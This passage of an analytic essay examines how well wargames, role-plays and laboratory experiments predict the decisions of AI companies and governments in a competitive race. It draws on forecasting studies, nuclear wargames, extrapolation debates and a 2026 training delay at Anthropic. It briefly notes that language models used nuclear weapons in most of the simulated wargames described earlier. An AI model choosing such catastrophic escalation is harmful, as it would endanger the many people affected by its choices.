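| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
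| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Most people don't expect this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and others how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for inexperienced role-players.

Repeating a role-play also helped. The most common outcome among the groups matched the real decision in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer matched in only three. This is another reason to be cautious about a wargame with only one session.

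### Why acting might work better than thinking

Role-players might do well simply because they consider each side's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, tested this by asking people to think through the roles without acting them out. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time, and second-year university students were right 33% of the time. Chance was 28%, and groups who acted out the roles scored 60%.

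So role-play's advantage seems to come from the interaction between players. Another person responds to each offer, whereas someone thinking alone has to guess the response, then the reply to that response, and so on. If this explanation is right, exercises in which a single American committee imagines what China will do lack the feature that makes role-play accurate.

Past cases can also help forecast decisions. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that people who systematically compared a conflict with similar ones were right 45% of the time, less often than with role-play but more often than experts who used no formal method.

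### How far to trust the 62%

Eight conflicts is a small sample, however many groups played each one. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, role-players would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming out ahead in all eight, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the conflicts could still be unusual, because Green chose ones with readily available information and acknowledges that this may have left out the kinds in which game theory does well.

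The game theorists may also have applied little game theory. Five economics students rated the experts' explanations for evidence of it, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. The experts were busy volunteers who spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Those who spent longer did no better, but a team paid to build a proper model might have done better.

For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the real decision was known. A list written during a live conflict might leave out what eventually happens. But role-players averaged 71% on the two conflicts whose lists were written beforehand, the football and nurses' disputes, and 59% on the other six, so there is no sign that writing the lists afterwards inflated the scores. Green also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, and for three conflicts most of them thought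 that no option fully matched what had happened.

Most of this evidence comes from Armstrong and Green, who both favour role-play. Armstrong supplied the role-play data for four of the first six conflicts and then wrote a favourable commentary on Green's paper. Armstrong also discloses telling Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Experimenters who know the real decision can unintentionally steer participants towards it, though none of this shows that the results are wrong. Armstrong suggests that someone who believes in game theory should repeat the study, which would be the best way to settle the matter.

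Even if the 62% figure is right, it applies to a single decision chosen from a short list. A wargame about AI covers years of decisions, and its players can try almost anything. If each decision had an independent 62% chance of matching reality, all five decisions in a sequence would match only about 9% of the time ($0.62^5$).

### The hits people remember

People who defend wargames often point to games that correctly predicted later events. Green gives the example of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. Before the market changed in 1999, its executives role-played the managers of competing companies. The competitors' behaviour in the role-play was so different from what the executives expected that they ignored it. A manager later said the exercise had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost."

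Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a better-known case from the Vietnam War, a role-play in which senior US officers tested the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. Not bombing produced a better result than limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored this. The description fits the Sigma games, a classified series that the Pentagon held in the 1960s. The United States began sustained bombing in 1965, and it did not make North Vietnam give up.

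The game correctly predicted that bombing would disappoint. But its main conclusion compared three strategies, and the United States could follow only one, so nobody can check whether the war would have gone better without bombing. To know how often such games were right, we would also need to know what the other games predicted.

Games that made wrong predictions are easy to forget because people have little reason to talk about them. Contact Energy's executives would probably not have mentioned the role-play if the market had behaved as they expected.

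When many games are played, some will also match later events by luck. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that naval officers had played out a war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. That is a good reason to use games to prepare people, but it is weak evidence that games can predict events. If each of 20 games has a 10% chance of resembling what later happens, there is an 88% chance that at least one will ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). The officers couldn't have known beforehand which of their games would prove accurate.

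Games can also change the decisions they anticipate. If a game convinces a president that a blockade would lead to war, and the president drops the idea, the predicted war never happens and the game looks wrong. A game can instead make its prediction come true, since a government that sees its rivals race in a game may decide to race first. Some AI company staff have already played Intelligence Rising, so their later choices aren't fully independent of it.

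A fair record would include every game, with its predictions written down in advance. It would also show how often each outcome occurred in the games, because a minority result can be a useful warning. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties that ended with the parties cancelling the contract. The forecasts of people using their own judgment implied a 12% chance of cancellation, and role-plays implied 42%. Both methods made agreement the likelier outcome, but the role-plays gave much more reason to prepare for a cancellation.

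### Nuclear games in which nobody launches

Officials who played nuclear wargames during the Cold War often held back, which suggests that wargames don't always make people reckless. In the AI wargames described earlier, however, players often attacked each other, and language models used nuclear weapons in most of their games.

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of games in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. Players decided against launching partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

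The players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons matches history. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that US leaders have almost never been willing to use them. This is an easy test, though, because almost any explanation of nuclear restraint since 1945 predicts the same thing. The reasons players gave are more useful because historians can look for the same reasons in the records of real crises.

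The surviving records may also be unrepresentative. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues warn that declassification can bias what researchers see, according to Tecott's review of their work. A government might first release the games that make its officials look sensible.

The players' experience of war may have made them cautious. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political-military games in the 1950s, describes a staff that included many people who had fled or lived through the Second World War. Few of them took nuclear war lightly. People who play an AI company's chief executive have no comparable memory of an AI disaster.

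Players in SIGNAL, the online nuclear game with the unlabelled map, showed much less restraint. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. In each game, three players controlled imaginary countries for five rounds and competed for territory, resources and infrastructure. Two of the players had nuclear weapons. In 209 games they had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had smaller or more specialised ones. Researchers have long argued over whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely.

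The published estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games, whether or not they had the additional types. Some players may have launched in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. Excluding that round lowers the figures to about 61% without the additional types and 66% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Wargames don't always produce conflict escalation. Officials who played them during the Cold War imagined burning cities and worried about how others would judge them. In SIGNAL, which is played in a browser, a high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons on a map, and the player who uses it faces no consequences outside the game. The two groups of players also differed, but the rules and stakes probably explain much of the difference in escalation.

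Written scenarios can have the same weakness. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use happens in planners' scenarios but not in practice, and considers what would change if the scenarios included the political difficulty of using nuclear weapons. An AI wargame could leave out similar difficulties. A player can order an attack on a rival's data centre in one sentence, while a real leader would have to persuade generals, allies and probably a cabinet.

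Games can also reveal dangers people don't expect. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports on a crisis game with 580 players that tested how cyberattacks might affect nuclear decisions. Confidence in their ability to hack the other side encouraged players to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than players' fear that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable, which didn't make them rush to strike first. If AI works similarly, a side confident in its lead could be as dangerous as one that is behind and afraid.

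### Do experts play differently?

Experts are not much better than students at predicting what others will decide. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarises a study by Green and Armstrong in which experts predicted 32% of decisions correctly and students 29%, while guessing at random would have got 28% right.

There is less evidence on whether experts act differently when they play. In the nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Both bargained for an hour and a half without agreeing, while most other groups finished within an hour. When Green asked what would have happened if they had continued, both groups chose the real settlement. Experience may have made them tougher bargainers without changing the likely result, but two groups are too few to establish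 that.

Green also tried assigning roles by ability in the steel investment role-play. Self-described natural leaders played the chairman, and people good with numbers played the finance director or chief planner. Five of the eight groups set up this way matched the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles.

SIGNAL offers a much larger comparison. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences in overall nuclear use between games with more educated or expert players and games with fewer. There were some exceptions:

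- Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon, though this fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.
- Each additional player with a background in national security raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%, and this difference was statistically significant.

These results point in opposite directions, and Reddie and Goldblum made enough comparisons that a few might look significant by chance. They also separately analyzed whether each player used nuclear weapons. The main estimates in that analysis are identical to those for whole games, and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is exactly doubled, so the analysis appears to count each game's result once for each nuclear player. If so, it adds no information about which players used nuclear weapons.

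The evidence so far suggests that students and online volunteers can often stand in for ordinary professionals, but it doesn't show that they can stand in for a president or an AI company's chief executive. Very few people have held such jobs, and a background in national security could mean only a few years as a junior analyst. Researchers could at least have AI company managers and students play the same game, to see whether managers play differently from the young players in many AI exercises.

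### Generating hypotheses or testing them

Wargamers disagree about what kind of knowledge their games provide. Some see a game mainly as a source of hypotheses. A good session shows players a problem they hadn't thought of, and researchers then use other methods to find out how common or serious it is. Others think games can also test hypotheses if researchers control them properly and repeat them often enough.

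Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that each way of learning about conflict, such as history or practical experience, has its own rules for separating error from truth, and treats war gaming as a distinct method. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues, who come from academic political science, recommend using games to explain why things happen rather than to predict what will happen. Tecott disagrees with that advice, but thinks researchers should avoid wargames when good real-world data are available.

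To generate good hypotheses, a game needs knowledgeable players who take it seriously and are free to do things its designers didn't expect. It also needs a careful record of the players' reasons for acting. It doesn't need many repetitions, but someone has to test the hypotheses afterwards, and often no one does. A vivid game can then become the main evidence for a claim it was only supposed to suggest.

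Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, complain that wargaming's "guild-like communities" have often resisted advances in social science. Lakkaraju and Reddie, who worked on the wargame SIGNAL, say researchers must be able to repeat an experimental game from the same starting conditions, change one thing at a time, and record moves and messages clearly. They say researchers should also stay out of the play. SIGNAL replaces the facilitator with fixed rules and gives players several ways to win, so that the game doesn't force them into a war.

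Meeting these requirements takes many games. Even with 425 games, the estimated effect of the additional weapons in SIGNAL is very imprecise. If players use nuclear weapons in 73% of games without the additional weapons, the results are compatible with anything from 64% to 81% in games with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 73% to 78%, researchers would need about 1,150 games of each kind. No AI wargame with human players has come close to that number. Researchers could detect larger effects with fewer games, so they should start with changes that might matter a lot, such as letting players verify an agreement.

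The answer can also depend on the method. When Reddie and Goldblum put similar crises to people in a survey, the additional weapons clearly made nuclear use more likely. The wargame result is imprecise enough that it may not conflict with the survey result. But if the two do conflict, more games won't show which is closer to reality, because there has been no nuclear war since 1945 to compare them with.

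Tecott raises the related problem that every game starts with a particular story about how the crisis began. A thousand repetitions of one story about Taiwan could give a precise answer that doesn't apply to any other crisis. To test a general claim, researchers therefore need to vary the story as well as the factor they are studying.

SIGNAL can show whether a new weapon changes how its players behave, but not whether leaders would behave the same way. Green could check the results of the role-plays against what actually happened, although the role-plays didn't isolate why the parties decided as they did.

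Nobody seems to have checked role-play predictions against AI companies' real decisions, although such a study would be fairly cheap to run. AI companies regularly face decisions that become public within months, such as whether to delay a model or sign a safety agreement. Researchers could list the possible decisions, have 20 groups act out the negotiation with people playing the rivals, and publish the results before the company decides. They could also ask experts and forecasters to predict the same decisions. After 20 or 30 cases, we would know whether role-play predicts AI companies' decisions as well as it predicted a nurses' strike.

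## When findings carry over from a simulation to companies and governments

Nobody has checked role-plays against AI companies' real decisions, so anyone who uses a simulation to predict those decisions has to argue that its findings carry over. Philosophers call this step extrapolation. Francesco Guala, who studies the methods of economics, described it as a minor scandal in the philosophy of science.

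A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. In the simulation, people did X. For example, they were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did.
2. The simulation shares certain features with the real case, such as a close rival and a large prize for finishing first.
3. So real companies and governments will tend to do X too.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps alone. Something other than the shared features may have caused the players' behaviour, and a company may have something the players lacked, such as a legal department, that prevents it. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, adds that an extrapolation needs assumptions about how the two groups are alike, and evidence or background knowledge to support them.

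How much support a finding needs to carry over depends on the conclusion. It's easiest to argue that a cause will have some effect in the new setting, harder to argue that the effect will be the same, and hardest to predict its size when the two settings differ. One way to predict the size is to adjust for the mix of people. Suppose bold participants choose Unsafe 70% of the time and cautious ones 40%. If half the participants are bold, the overall rate is 55%. If 80% of AI executives are bold, the adjusted prediction is 64%. But this works only if bold executives act like bold volunteers, and whether they do is much of what we wanted to find out.

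The philosopher Nancy Cartwright recommends writing an extrapolation out as a complete argument, so that people can examine every premise. An argument from the Nottingham raffles that disclosure would reduce wasteful spending on AI might run as follows:

1. Seeing rivals' spending reduced overspending in the raffles.
2. It did so by helping people work out how much was worth spending.
3. AI companies overspend partly because they lack this information.
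4. Nothing about AI companies cancels the effect.
5. So disclosure would reduce overspending by at least some AI companies.

The experiment supports the first premise and, to some extent, the second. The third and fourth are about companies, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere. The fourth is doubtful, because a board that learns a rival's budget may match it.

Findings from games between language models need a longer argument to carry over, first from models to people and then from ordinary people to leaders. Trott suggests in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in research on language models are really questions about the limits of extrapolation.

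### Is this another argument from analogy?

The three-step argument from a game to AI developers has the same form as the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which some people turned to simulations to avoid. In that comparison, the builders of the atomic bomb hurried, AI developers are in a situation that shares some features with theirs, and so AI developers will hurry. Guala has also analysed extrapolation from experiments as a kind of analogy.

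Researchers can change one feature of a simulation at a time, which they can't do with a past case. An analogy is useful only to the extent that the shared features affect the outcome, and researchers can test whether they do by changing a feature and running the game again. Fernández Domingos and Han raised the maximum risk from 60% to 90% under otherwise identical rules, and participants chose Unsafe about as often. The Manhattan Project combined a war, a feared rival, secrecy and almost unlimited public money, and nobody can run it again without the war to see whether the scientists would still have hurried.

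This is a real advantage over historical parallels, but only for the features researchers vary. Fernández Domingos and Han deliberately kept the competition the same, so their experiment tests an analogy about risk much better than one about competition. The core rules of Intelligence Rising also stayed the same for all 43 games. Existing AI simulations are therefore not much better than a historical parallel as evidence that competition makes developers careless, though researchers could easily improve them by varying the competition.

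Some features of these studies are also very hard to vary. Every participant agreed to take part and knew that nobody would die. If that knowledge makes people reckless, changing the prize or the number of rivals won't reveal it.

Historians can also make comparisons. If several past races differed in secrecy but were otherwise similar, historians could learn something about the effects of secrecy by comparing them. But there have been few real races, and they usually differ in many ways at once.

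### The extrapolator's circle

To show that a game resembles the AI race in the ways that matter, we need to know what drives AI companies' behaviour. But if we knew that, we could predict their behaviour without the game. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

The problem of extrapolation also arises when researchers use animals to study human disease. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on that subject, says any solution must explain how an extrapolation can be justified when the animal and the human differ in relevant ways, and how anyone can tell that the animal is suitable while knowing little about the human. Its answer, which Steel also adopts, is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the animal, then check some of those steps in people. For instance, if a chemical gives rats cancer by damaging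 their DNA, doctors can look for the same damage in exposed workers without waiting for tumours.

Late steps are especially useful because differences earlier in the process often show up there. Suppose that when a company falls behind, its executives expect to lose customers, become worried, and shorten safety testing as a result. Researchers can't observe the worry, but they might be able to find out whether testing got shorter after a rival's release. If testing did get shorter, it would matter less whether executives feel the same fear as volunteers.

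Khosrowi points out a remaining difficulty. If records from 40 releases clearly showed that companies cut testing whenever they fell behind, the experiment would add almost nothing, because the records would already answer the question. If the conclusion would be the same had the experiment come out the other way, the experiment isn't contributing to it.

The records will probably be few and ambiguous, and not much use alone. Testing might get shorter because the tests improved, or because a new model differed little from the last one. An experiment that put randomly chosen players behind could add a lot by showing that falling behind can cause people to cut safety work. The records would then only need to show that something similar happens in companies, which the experiment can't show by itself.

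### Builders who bid like students

The most common complaint about laboratory experiments is that the participants are students. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested whether this matters by giving construction executives and economics students the same task. Participants bid for the right to supply an item, and the lowest bid won. Bidders didn't know what the item would cost to make, but each received a private estimate that could be wrong by up to a stated amount.

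The danger in such an auction is that the lowest bidder is usually the one with the lowest estimate, which is probably too low. Economists call this the winner's curse. With $N$ bidders and estimates that can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest estimate is below the true cost by an average of

$$\frac{N-1}{N+1}\,\varepsilon$$

With four bidders and a maximum error of $12, the lowest estimate is on average $7.20 below the true cost. A bidder whose estimate is $100 should therefore expect a cost of about $107.20 if that estimate turns out to be the lowest. Winning with a bid of $105 would appear to earn the bidder $5 but would lose $2.20 on average.

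The students lost an average of 37 cents per auction, when theory predicted a profit of $5.02. The executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, lost $1.01, when theory predicted a profit of $5.42. In both groups, about two-thirds of the winning bids were too low to make money on average. When the number of bidders rose to seven, the executives correctly bid slightly higher, but not by enough to stop their losses from growing. Experience didn't keep these five executives from losing money, but with so few of them, the experiment can't rule out a modest difference between the groups.

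Yet the same people ran successful businesses. Dyer and colleagues think they had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own market but didn't help in the laboratory. After hearing the instructions, one participant asked what their overhead was supposed to be. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions*, a later study of the industry, adds that the industry has ways to let contractors out of bids that are too low. Contractors' own costs also differ, so a low bid isn't always a mistake.

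Professionals may do much better than students at a task they perform every month, but no better at an unfamiliar one. Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be worst in new markets and those where participants come and go. For AI companies, experience should reduce overspending in routine decisions, such as how much computing power to rent. It should help much less with a decision nobody has made before, such as whether to deploy the first AGI.

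Professionals can also differ from students in how they treat other people. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes an experiment in which chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting than students there, and more trustworthy. If AI executives are similar, student experiments may make agreements look harder to reach than they are. But the sums may have been too small for the executives to care about losing them.

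### Politicians and the public

For governments, the equivalent question is whether politicians and officials respond to a situation as ordinary people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same randomised experiment on members of the public and on elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he adjusted for the large number of tests, the effects differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 comparisons, or about 12%.

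Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, weaken this apparent support for using ordinary participants. When they removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, the share with a significant difference between elites and the public rose to 23%. More importantly, most of the experiments had no clear effect on either group. Only 28 results showed a clear effect on the public and 30 on elites. If a news story changes nobody's mind, the two groups will look alike, but this doesn't show that they would respond alike to a real crisis.

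The public and elites differed significantly in 43% of the results with a clear effect on the public, and in 63% of those with a clear effect on elites. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because choosing results in which one group responded strongly also selects some that were strong by chance. The true share is probably between 12% and 63%, which is too wide a range to support many conclusions.

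Guntermann and Lenz also compared members of the elite and the public who hadn't received the experimental treatment, and found the two groups much more alike. Their average answers across questions had a correlation of 0.87. A survey of the public may therefore be a fair guide to which policies officials favour, but a poorer one to how a shock would change officials' minds.

Facing strong competition may affect how people behave more than holding office does. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Willingness was highest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Politicians weren't randomly assigned to districts, so competition may not be the cause. If it is,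 a president facing a close and threatening rival might break more rules than a volunteer who plays the president without that pressure.

### Groups, money and being watched

Levitt and List use a simple model to predict how behaviour will change outside the laboratory. The value a person gets from an action $a$ is

$$U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)$$

where $W$ is the effect on the person's wealth and $M$ is the moral cost or benefit. The amount at stake is $v$, the strength of social norms and laws against the action is $n$, and $s$ is how closely others are watching. A company and a laboratory participant differ in all three.

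Large stakes probably make agreements to slow down harder to keep than they are in the laboratory, though the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people could give part of a sum of money to a stranger, and the median gift fell from 40% of the sum to 20% when the sum rose from $10 to $100. Raising the stakes also made trust break down in another game. But going from $10 to $40 made no visible difference in a third study, and in a fourth, people cared about fairness at both low and high stakes.

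We can't say how much harder people would compete for much larger stakes. An AI company competing for $10 billion has more than a billion times as much at stake as someone competing for £2, a far larger difference than the tenfold increase from $10 to $100. Large stakes also give people a reason to think harder and hire advisers, which should reduce overspending that comes from mistakes.

The effect on safety could be positive or negative. In Levitt and List's model, the moral cost of an action rises with the harm it does to others, so an executive might refuse to risk a million lives even for an enormous reward.

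People usually behave better when somebody is watching. In an experiment where participants could share $10, 46% gave at least $3 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result.

List found a similar pattern among sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, even though they didn't have to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was studying them. There, paying more bought little extra quality unless the buyer could check the card's condition and might come back. The people were the same, so the change in setting must explain the difference.

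Outsiders can check an AI company's published safety tests, much as a buyer can have a trading card graded, and customers and regulators will deal with the company again. Outsiders are unlikely ever to check the security of a system that only employees use. Reputation, law and repeated dealings should therefore make companies more careful than anonymous participants in experiments, but only about work that outsiders can see. For hidden work, wargames may overstate how careful companies would be, because a facilitator sees every secret move and players who want to look responsible may behave better than a company would in private.

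A game's name can also change how people play it. Levitt and List describe research on the prisoner's dilemma in which the rate of cheating differed greatly depending on whether participants thought they were playing the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. An exercise that its organisers call a race will probably produce more racing than one with the same rules and a different name.

In the contest experiments, pairs who discussed a bid spent less than individuals, while groups whose members each contributed separately overspent even more than individuals did. Sheremeta's 2018 review reports that members put in more effort when the group divides its prize by contribution than when it splits the prize equally. It also reports that total effort is highest when the members' contributions are added together, and that members leave the work to others least often when the group is only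 as strong as its weakest member.

AI capability research is probably closer to the case where contributions add up, since a company can usually use another researcher or chip. Security is closer to the weakest-member case, because an intruder needs only one way in. A large national effort might therefore overspend heavily on capability without its members neglecting security to the same degree. This is a guess based on contests between small groups, and large organisations have problems that small groups don't, such as managers who never hear about a weak point.

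### Economists on both sides

Levitt and List conclude that researchers should be very cautious about applying laboratory results to other people or situations. They still see some use for laboratory experiments, since a theory can help predict how behaviour will change outside the laboratory. But they prefer field experiments, which randomly assign people to conditions in their normal surroundings.

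The economist Colin Camerer disagreed, in a reply that *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (Kremer, 2024) reviews. Camerer distinguishes two views of what experiments are for. On the "policy" view, an experiment has to predict behaviour in a particular setting outside the laboratory. On the "scientific" view, every experiment tests general claims about how rules, incentives and people's characteristics affect behaviour, and a field experiment at a card show is no more general than an experiment at a university. Camerer also argues that laboratory and field results have usually agreed when researchers matched the tasks closely.

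Coppock and Green (2014) provide some independent support for this in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. They reviewed experiments that researchers had run in both the laboratory and the field, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the effects in the two settings. Treatments with larger effects in the laboratory therefore tended to have larger effects in the field, but this doesn't mean that 73% of findings carry over or that the effects are the same size. If every effect were ten times larger in the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1. Coppock and Green also warn that the result may be distorted because researchers choose which comparisons to make ad hoc.

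In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List replied to Camerer that strong conclusions require more field experiments linking the laboratory to the settings of interest.

For AI races, Camerer is more convincing about the direction of effects, and Levitt and List about their size. The contest experiments fit this division, since theory correctly predicted most of what raises or lowers spending but not how much people spend. Camerer's scientific view also doesn't help someone forecast what one company will do next year, because that depends on the company's particular setting.

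Field experiments on AI races will be hard to run. Nobody could randomly give one developer a lead in AGI. A government could require randomly chosen developers to publish their safety tests a year before the others, but there are so few leading developers that chance differences between them could easily hide the effect.

### What 43 games without a delay can prove

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. If each game were an independent draw from the real situations developers will face, this would be strong evidence. Let $p$ be the true chance of a delay. The chance of seeing none in 43 games is $(1-p)^{43}$, and to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this equal to 5%:

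$$(1-p)^{43} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.067$$

With 95% confidence, the true rate at which developers wait would be below about 7%, which would be alarming.

The games weren't independent, though, because the same three facilitators ran all of them and swapped lessons as they went. The formula for repeated games by one language model applies here too. If the results of any two games have a correlation of 0.1, the 43 games provide only as much information as about eight independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 7% to about 30%. At the extreme, if each facilitator's habits fully determined the result, there would be only three independent observations and the limit would be 63%. The calculation also assumes that a team had the chance to delay in every game, but in some games no team did.

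More facilitators could fix the lack of independence, but more games of the same kind wouldn't make the sample representative. Groups found out about the game by word of mouth and tended to be interested in AI already. They also played under victory conditions that made the game, in its designers' words, "implicitly" zero-sum. Running more games would only give a more precise estimate of how often similar people delay under similar rules.

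Another approach is to ask how much the result should change somebody's mind. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that real developers would never delay for safety and a 50% chance that they sometimes would. If they would never delay, a result of no delays in the games is very likely, say 95%. But it's also fairly likely if they sometimes would, because a competitive game may discourage waiting and the players had nothing real to fear. Call that 60%. Your belief in "never" should then become

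$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

So after 43 games, your estimate should rise from 50% to about 61%. These inputs are illustrative, and others would be reasonable. The result depends most on the 60% chance of seeing no delays in the games even if real developers sometimes wait. Someone who put that chance at only 10% should end up at 90%. People who disagree about what the games show may therefore be disagreeing about how much the rules pushed players to deploy.

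Running the same game again would add little evidence, because whatever prevented delays in the first 43 games would probably prevent them in the next 43. A game with different victory conditions could add much more. Suppose all the teams won together whenever anyone deployed a safe system, and 43 of these games again produced no delays. If the chance of that result were 90% when real developers never delay and 30% when they sometimes do, belief that they never delay would rise from 61% to about 83%. But a single real delay for safety would refute that claim, however many games supported it.

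### Checking simulations against the past

The obvious way to test simulations is to compare them with decisions people have already made. Green did this and found that role-players matched the real decision about 60% of the time. But anyone who turns to simulations because they think past decisions are no guide to AI can't then use this test to show that role-play will work for AI.

People can rely on history by drawing a single parallel, as when they predict that AI developers will rush because the builders of the atomic bomb did. They can also use history to measure how accurate a method is, as when they trust role-play because it did well on eight varied conflicts. A weather forecaster does the same when checking a model against the past ten years, which doesn't require assuming that tomorrow will resemble any particular day in that period.

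A track record is also harder to cherry-pick than a historical parallel. If people cut safety work in ten of 20 past technological rivalries and didn't in the other ten, a writer can find a good parallel for either prediction. A method tested on all 20 gets a single score that includes its failures. This protection disappears if researchers choose the cases after seeing the results or publish only the successes. Coppock and Green are cautious about their own correlation for the same reason.

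Relying on a method's measured accuracy still assumes that the future will resemble the past. The method has to work about as well on AI decisions as on the test cases, and a nurses' pay dispute is very different from a decision about superintelligence. A fair track record addresses the concern that people pick whichever historical parallel suits them. But if someone thinks AI is unlike anything that has happened before, a track record made up of ordinary disputes has the same weakness as a comparison with the Manhattan Project.

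History can also shape a simulation through its rules. A designer who has to decide how likely a cyberattack is to succeed, or how a government would respond to one, will probably draw on past cases. Someone who rejects all historical evidence would have to reject those rules too, and little of the game would remain without them.

Testing simulations on recent decisions by AI companies would reduce the gap without removing it. These decisions involve the right companies and often the same executives, but so far they have been about products that nobody expected to decide the future. If role-play predicted 20 of them well, we would have more reason to trust it on the next product launch than on the first decision about AGI. Researchers could measure how quickly its accuracy falls as the stakes rise by scoring small decisions separately from the largest ones, such as whether to delay a flagship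 model for several months. If role-play were just as accurate on the largest decisions, we would have more reason to trust it on even bigger ones.

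## What developers and governments have done so far, set against the predictions

AI companies and governments have already made some of the kinds of decisions that simulations try to predict. Since 2023 they have written and revised safety policies, restricted chip sales, opened talks with rivals and, in one case, delayed training a model. We can compare this record only roughly with the five claims in the race argument, because nobody wrote down precise predictions beforehand and most of the real decisions had much lower stakes than those in the games.

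### A delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until January looks like a counterexample to Intelligence Rising, in which no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. At the same time, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend), according to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

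So a company near the front can slow down by itself, which contradicts the strongest version of the race argument, that competition leaves developers no choice. It doesn't contradict the finding from the games, because the players faced a different decision. They had a finished system that could win the game immediately, whereas Anthropic hadn't started training its model, which isn't expected to settle the race on the day it comes out. The closest parallel in the games is the pauses that some players agreed to before anyone had AGI, although Anthropic didn't wait for its rivals to agree.

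The pause in general release is a little closer to the game, since it can apply to finished models. But Anthropic still sells its existing models, and it has promised only to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. A company would match the players' choice only if it had built AGI and left it switched off while a rival caught up.

The six-week delay may also do little for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learns when training begins.

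The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent. They think the effect is small because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to about 85 km/h.

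A delay can do almost nothing for safety and still be expensive for the company, which might lose customers by launching six weeks late. The expense matters more to the race argument than the safety benefit does, because the argument is about whether a competitor will give anything up to be careful.

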